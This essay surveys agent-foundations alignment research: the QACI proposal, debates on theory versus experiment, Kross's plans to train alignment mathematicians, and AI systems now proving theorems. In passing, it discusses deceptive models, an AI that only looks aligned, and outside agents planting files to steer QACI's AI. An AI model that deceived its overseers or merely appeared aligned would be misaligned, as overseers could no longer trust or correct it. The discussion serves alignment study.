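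The AI considers mathematical models of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and locates the two files in each. Then comes the counterfactual replacement. In each model $w$, the AI swaps the random data for a question $q$ that people actually care about, and works out what Alice would have saved a day later. It doesn't have to simulate her whole day if it can estimate the answer some other way. If she needs longer, she can write notes that become the question in another copy of the interval, and continue for as many days as she likes. In the end she returns a function $U_w$ that gives every possible action a number. In a simplified version, the AI scores an action $a$ by

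$$S(a)=\sum_w P(w)\,U_w(a)$$

and takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose two models fit the files, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the AI can either act now or wait. In the first model, Alice's function gives 0.6 to acting and 0.8 to waiting. In the second, it gives 0.9 to acting and 0.1 to waiting. Acting scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 and waiting scores 0.73, so the AI waits. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, acting would score 0.69 and waiting 0.59, so the AI would act.

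So a lot depends on the weights, which nobody can check directly. A known worry is that some simple model might contain intelligent beings who plant copies of the files to influence the AI. The swap is also a problem because Alice's computer may have backed up the original file, and it isn't obvious whether the AI should change the backup as well. Alice might still give a bad answer after thinking for a thousand copied days.

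QACI's biggest difficulty is that it needs an AI that will pursue any goal its developers write as a formula, and nobody knows how to build one. Developers train today's models to behave in certain ways, not to pursue a goal written as a formula. QACI therefore depends on somebody else solving most of the problem of steering an AI's cognition. Leake's group published a formal statement of the goal in 2023, but QACI is still only a proposal.

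Kross played a modest part in this work. In a short post from the time, Kross mentions working with Orthogonal and planning to draft "really rudimentary" requirements for the action that the first AI in QACI would take. Kross also wanted to match the problems QACI is supposed to solve with those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but planned to finish learning the basic math of causation first.

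### A theory without experiments

In August 2025, Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* addressed how researchers who spend years on definitions like these will find out if they have gone wrong. He wrote that he can hardly think how an experiment would be relevant to his current work, and that being asked for one feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. He thinks people already have enough information about agents but haven't understood it, and that they can make progress without experiments, as Alan Turing did when he worked out what computers can do.

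Two commenters doubted that history. As they remembered it, Turing was trying to settle a problem in pure mathematics, and his practical work on computers came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident of this. If they are right, Turing's work is still an example of untested mathematics that turned out to be useful, but a poor example of someone finding the right theory by setting out to solve a practical problem.

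The longest reply came from a commenter who doesn't work in AI safety and whose account is now anonymous. The commenter argued that people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. They also said that researchers can test their ideas on humans and current AI models. They saw little reason to expect a theory of agents that applies to neither to apply to the first really powerful AI, which they thought would probably be just as messy.

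Another reader, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that came from pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines. The dissenter replied that scientists then checked such ideas against experiments and rejected many of them. I find the dissenter's reply stronger because Altair's critics were asking how anyone recognizes a bad theory, and aysja's examples show where good ones can start.

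Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which physicists can't test because its effects appear at energies far out of reach. Altair answered that he wants a theory of agency in general, with predictions that people can test on current and near-future systems. When Showell asked for examples, Cole Wyeth offered his prediction that language models would do fairly well, without extra training, at a task based on an idealized way of learning that weighs every possible program by its length. They apparently do, but Wyeth called the connection to theory very loose, and the prediction is about learning, not goals.

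Altair also clarified that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. This answer is reasonable for one researcher but harder for a funder to accept, because a project that is going well would look the same as one that is going nowhere for most of a decade.

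This objection applies less to Wentworth, because he can check his mathematics against gases, circuits and trained networks. He says the test of a True Name is whether it works both in proofs and in practice. The dissenter was unconvinced, pointing out that Wentworth's one attempt to turn the theory quickly into a working product had failed.

Some people reply, as in a comment on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, that experiments can't settle the matter because nobody can run them on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. This limit doesn't favour theory over prosaic alignment, since nobody can check a theorem's assumptions against a nonexistent superintelligence either.

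### Does progress have to look like theory?

The same dissenter had raised the lack of feedback in December 2024, in a comment on a "postmortem" in which Wentworth accused most alignment researchers of working on easy problems and avoiding the hard ones. Wentworth had praised physicists for making progress on the hard problems. The dissenter suspected that physicists do well because they can test their theories, and complained that QACI and the work of Kosoy, Altair and Wentworth ignored what today's AI is like. The dissenter admitted to not fully endorsing this. Someone else defended Wentworth's work on abstraction, arguing that to find out whether a model is deceptive you have to know what deception looks like inside it, and that it's easy to mistake a model's knowledge of other people's lies for a plan to lie.

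A different reply more seriously challenges the claim that steering needs theory. For years, many language researchers insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and had made no progress on real understanding. Their criticism had some merit, but the networks kept improving, and researchers who tried to capture the essence of language directly did no better. Prosaic alignment might look just as shallow and still be making progress. Wentworth answered that most of it wouldn't remain useful as AI changed. But he made an exception for interpretability, which he said would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seem to have. Kross, who relies on Wentworth's ideas, is more suspicious of interpretability than Wentworth is.

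The analogy with language research has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's appeal to the history of deep learning. People could see the models improving, but they may not notice when an AI only looks aligned.

David Manheim defended mathematical safety work in 2023, partly on its record. Theorists had described many of the problems that safety researchers now study in real systems years before those systems existed. Such work can be useful before the theory is finished, and experimenters can test it later, which partly answers the complaint about feedback. Supporters also argue that alignment problems come in waves. If prosaic methods succeed with the first human-level AI, people will still have to align the stronger systems that come after it, and methods that depend on humans checking the results may stop working. If so, theorists would have more time, though by then AI systems may be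 doing the mathematics.

None of these critics were answering Kross, and some of their objections don't apply to Kross's position. Kross doesn't share Altair's indifference to experiments, and planned to trace a thought through a real network. The lack of feedback is a serious objection to QACI, but it barely weakens the modest claim that steering a mind takes some theory. Shah's doubts matter more, because Kross uses retargeting as the example of what excellent interpretability could achieve. If a capable AI is a messy collection of specialized habits with no outermost search, it will be even harder to tell whether a change has constrained all of its behaviour. Kross would then be right that people need a theory, but would have less reason to expect a tidy mathematical one.

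Not everyone who does this work wants more people to join. *My research agenda in agent foundations* recommends that the next available person help slow AI down instead. The researcher who wrote it stayed in theory only because of a particular talent for it.

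## Can enough people learn the mathematics in time?

In *Learning Math in Time for Alignment* (January 2024), Kross reckoned that five years was "almost reasonable" for learning a subfield or two of mathematics deeply enough to make original contributions. Learning enough for alignment may take longer, because nobody knows which mathematics it needs. Unless researchers can work backwards from a clear problem to the mathematics it requires, they have to learn a lot of mathematics in the hope that some of it fits, and perhaps invent more. Kross thought dangerous AI could be only a year or two away.

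So Kross's challenge is to understand a lot of mathematics deeply within a year or two. Better schooling for children would come too late even if AI took another twenty years. Memorizing formal rules isn't enough, since good mathematicians also rely on intuition they build over time, which is probably the hardest part to speed up.

The shorter timeline ended in January 2026 without a catastrophe. Someone who started when Kross wrote would now be more than halfway through a five-year course of study.

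### How much should a funder hedge?

Kross thinks large funders should have prepared for this possibility. He argues that a funder with $100 million who sees an 80% chance of dangerous AI arriving within five years should still pay for mathematical training and for research on making adults more intelligent, in case AI takes longer.

Kross doesn't work out how much to spend, but a simple model gives a figure. Assume that direct research helps only if AI comes early, that training helps only if it comes late, and that every doubling of either budget adds the same benefit. If $s$ is the number of millions spent on direct research, the funder should maximize

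$$0.8\ln s+0.2\ln(100-s)$$

The maximum is where $0.8/s=0.2/(100-s)$, which gives $s=80$. The other $20 million goes to training.

If training costs $200,000 per person per year, $20 million pays for twenty people to complete a five-year programme. If one in ten of them ends up doing original work on alignment, the funder gets two researchers. With an 80% chance that they arrive too late, the expected number who arrive in time is 0.4. That might be worth having in a field where Kross's hopes rested on one to twenty people, but at the same annual cost per person, the money would buy a hundred person-years of work from existing researchers.

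Direct research usually keeps some value even if AI comes late, which lowers the best amount to spend on training. The extra time also has to be long enough for graduates to do useful research. If AI arrives in year six, they get only one year. They also have to stay in alignment rather than take better-paid jobs building more powerful AI. The hedge loses much of its value if machines learn the mathematics before the students do.

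Intelligence enhancement is even less likely to succeed. Kross's favourite method in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* is ultrasound that changes brain activity without surgery. But ordinary ultrasound machines cost around $25,000, the ones for this purpose cost more, and Kross didn't expect anyone to make the method useful for alignment soon unless prices fell enormously. One reader objected to the whole idea, arguing that human intelligence outpacing human wisdom had caused the problem.

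### Mathopedia and the Formalization Office

Kross's main idea for faster learning goes back to a high-school calculus class. The class was calculating the volume of the vase you get by spinning the curve $y=x^2$ around its vertical axis, and Kross couldn't see why the answer wasn't infinite, since the vase is open at the top. Explanations from a good teacher didn't help. Then another student mentioned domain and range, and Kross understood at once. The curve goes on forever, but the question is only about part of it. At height $y$ the vase has radius $\sqrt{y}$, so its volume up to height $h$ is

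$$\int_0^h \pi y\,dy=\frac{\pi h^2}{2}$$

Kross concluded that someone who pays attention to an explanation and still doesn't understand it needs a different explanation. Mathopedia would be a wiki with a huge number of explanations for each advanced concept, starting with intuitive and visual ones and ending with technical definitions and many examples. In the dialogue, Kross also wanted it to be an "armory of mathematical tactics", where a researcher could look up which tools suit each kind of problem.

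Many websites already explain mathematics, including at least one called Mathopedia, and chatbots can now produce more explanations on request. The guide to tactics would be more useful, but whoever writes it would first have to know which tactics work on alignment problems.

Kross also wondered whether terse, badly written textbooks act as a filter, because only intelligent and conscientious people get through them. If Mathopedia removed that filter, more people could enter the field, but the field might get worse. Still, the filter seems a poor reason to keep mathematics hard to learn, since funders can select people by the quality of their research, which is what they care about anyway.

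A bigger problem is that a very effective way of learning mathematics would also help people who build more powerful AI. Kross says such a method can count as a dangerous capability, and asks anyone who finds one to share it only with people who want to use it for alignment. Kross kept a few ideas for learning software private for this reason, while admitting to "probably wildly overestimating" their usefulness. A public wiki with a large community of contributors probably couldn't follow the same rule.

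The other proposal, the Formalization Office, would hire mathematics graduate students to check alignment researchers' work. The students would state informal claims precisely, try to prove or disprove them, and post their findings under the original posts. They would have no power over the researchers. Kross thought it shouldn't take months for someone else to formalize one of Wentworth's results.

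This would give theorists some of the feedback they lack, but only on whether their reasoning is valid. A student can confirm that a theorem about natural latents follows from the definition without knowing whether anything in a real mind fits that definition.

Both projects are meant to move the field from what Kross calls "Scott-Alexander-level" mathematics to PhD level. The lower level, named after a popular blogger, means knowing statistics and probability and having a general idea of linear algebra. The higher level means using subjects such as topology and category theory fluently in research. Kross thought many people in the effective altruism movement had wrongly resigned themselves to being "words and stats people". Kross also thought the field was neglecting to search all of existing mathematics for useful results and to recruit mathematicians and physicists, even ones who aren't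 quite geniuses.

### Is the field short of talent or money?

In a post about alignment megaprojects, Kross writes that most researchers who take the risk of extinction seriously think the field is short of talented people rather than money. But if useful work takes extraordinary ability, the field has to spend more on finding and training people who have it, and the programmes that do this may themselves be short of money. Kross compares the search for such people to basketball, where top teams will consider almost anyone over seven feet tall.

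The post lists things someone with the resources of the US government could do, such as guarantee an income to everyone who works only on alignment, build a network of universities devoted to the subject, and move every alignment researcher to one place with cheap housing, "possibly by force". Kross also suggested finding out how far anyone can teach a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. Kross thought some of these ideas could be scaled down, but that the strangest would make sense only with full funding.

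The replies disagreed about whether the field lacked money or good projects. One reader said that grantmakers lacked good projects to fund, and that each new person brings drawbacks to a field as well as benefits. Another thought the field was clearly short of money, especially after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor. This reader knew of researchers who had given up prestigious careers for alignment, then borrowed from colleagues during long waits for promised grants. Both readers could be right, because a grantmaker can turn down weak proposals and still pay good researchers too late to keep them.

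Another critic thought Kross overstated the importance of geniuses such as John von Neumann, since the Manhattan Project had about 130,000 other workers. A sceptic asked how a funder that pays people indefinitely would tell researchers from scammers, and pointed out that ordinary research grants already solve this problem. This is a strong objection to the guaranteed income, but not to Mathopedia or the Formalization Office, because a funder can see whether either one produces anything.

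Kross also blames MIRI for the shortage of trained people, complaining that it worked slowly and in-house, and that money then followed the interests of the big AI companies. In the dialogue, Kross thinks this happened because the community noticed that it was bad at organization, and then wrongly decided that important scientists would be well-organized people who find their own way into the field. Kross says it is good for Newton to work out the mathematics of his day for himself, but bad for him to have to chop down trees to make notebooks.

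In MIRI's defense, a commenter on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* pointed out that the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning techniques, had been a hiring pipeline for MIRI for years. That is some training, though not the mathematical kind Kross wanted. Kross also suggests that slow investments in people never looked worthwhile to MIRI because it expected AI soon, both before and after the rise of machine learning. Kross accepts that critics have the benefit of hindsight. But the argument for hedging still applies, since an institute that gave even a small chance to longer timelines could have trained a few people for them.

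### Does theory have any value if AI comes first?

The same reasoning about time also counts against the research itself. Yudkowsky came to think there was too little time for agent foundations to have much effect. Kross partly concedes the point, writing that if timelines really are short now, it is too late for training programmes to help. Kross's remaining hope is that governance can provide more time.

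Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, gives a reason to do slow theoretical research even if nobody delays advanced AI. Future AI systems will probably do alignment research, and people will have to tell them what to work on. If people have partly developed a theory, they can ask an AI to continue it; otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what is worth studying. On this view, even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda can be useful, most of all in subjects such as agent foundations, which people had no hope of finishing by themselves.

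David Manheim agreed, adding that superintelligence might come long after the first AI of roughly human ability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the critic of interpretability, disagreed in a comment on Nesov's post, guessing that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. He granted that half a paper on decision theory would help an AI more than nothing, but objected that writing it takes time from work on governance or the safety of existing systems, and that the theory, if wrong, might mislead the AI. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

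Segerie's point about what people give up to do this work is hard to answer in general, because it depends on the person. A theorist with no gift for experiments or politics gives up little. But Nesov's argument supports a different kind of training from the one Kross proposed. If AI will finish the work, people mostly need to be able to pose problems well and may not need to be able to solve them.

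### AI has learned the mathematics

AI got good at mathematics faster than any programme could have trained people. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) describes the best systems as superhuman at solving open problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

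Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 372 results after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total would be at most about $11,000 per result. At that price, the million dollars for one trainee in the example above would buy about ninety results.

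AI can also do much of what Kross wanted from the Formalization Office, so a theorist no longer needs to wait for a graduate student to check a proof. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, which used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

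But Claude and OpenAI's model both had specific statements to prove. OpenAI's problems came from the existing mathematical literature, and Anthropic's project turned software tests into formal statements, such as that no input up to a certain size can make a program crash with a memory error. Everyone agrees what a crash is, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a neural network to have the goal its developers intended.

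Wentworth's leaking radio device, where a signal $X$ of −1, 0 or 1 leaks as $Y=X^2$, shows why this matters. If the designers define "safe" as having no correlation between the two, an AI could prove the device safe in one line:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=E[X^3]-E[X]\,E[X^2]=0-0=0$$

The proof is correct, but the device still leaks, so the definition is wrong. A better prover would have helped the designers only if it had also checked the definition.

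Professional software verifiers have run into the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and to "choosing the right abstractions". The problem even affects pure mathematics. OpenAI provided complete certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, for 42% of its results. Leech and colleagues pointed out four days after the release that somebody still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems.

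The gap is much wider for alignment. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of AI and safety theory said there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the dangers of advanced AI. Others replied that making proofs easier to produce still helps researchers find definitions, because they can test candidates faster. Someone who proposes a definition of a goal can ask an AI what follows from it, and drop the definition if it implies that every thermostat has goals. This should speed up work like Wentworth's considerably, but the researcher has to recognize a bad consequence, and in alignment the bad consequences may be less obvious than in the thermostat example.

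Mathematicians have the opposite difficulty. Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up the good open problems, though anyone can invent endless uninteresting ones, such as finding a very distant digit of pi. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean running short of drinking water. Agent foundations has plenty of important questions that still need to be made precise, and according to djbinder, the recent results have left most mathematicians shocked and disoriented. This may be the field's best chance yet to recruit them, and it may have a better reason to do so than the one Kross gave, because a mathematician's sense of which definitions are worth having is now scarcer than the ability to prove things.

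It still isn't clear what the recruits should read. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum thread, a contributor who had been away from agent foundations for a couple of years doubted that anyone could feasibly point newcomers to the key parts of the field. Learning more mathematics won't fix that, and a good introduction to the field might now do more for Kross's cause than Mathopedia.

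Anyone who can pay will also be able to use AI mathematicians. When a reader asked in 2023 whether language models could speed up theoretical safety work, Manheim answered that they might, but he didn't expect them to help it more than capabilities research. If they didn't, he thought models that could do this work would be a net loss, and he preferred to pause the development of more capable ones.

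The argument against Manheim is that safety needs theory more than capabilities research does. Developers can make AI more powerful by trying things and keeping what works, and theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past twenty years. Trial and error can't guarantee that a system will never fail. But theory may have contributed so little because good theory was scarce and hard to produce, and a developer with plenty of it could use it to design better training methods. Capabilities researchers also have an advantage in using AI mathematicians, since they can already specify precisely what they want, such as a lower error in predicting the next word.
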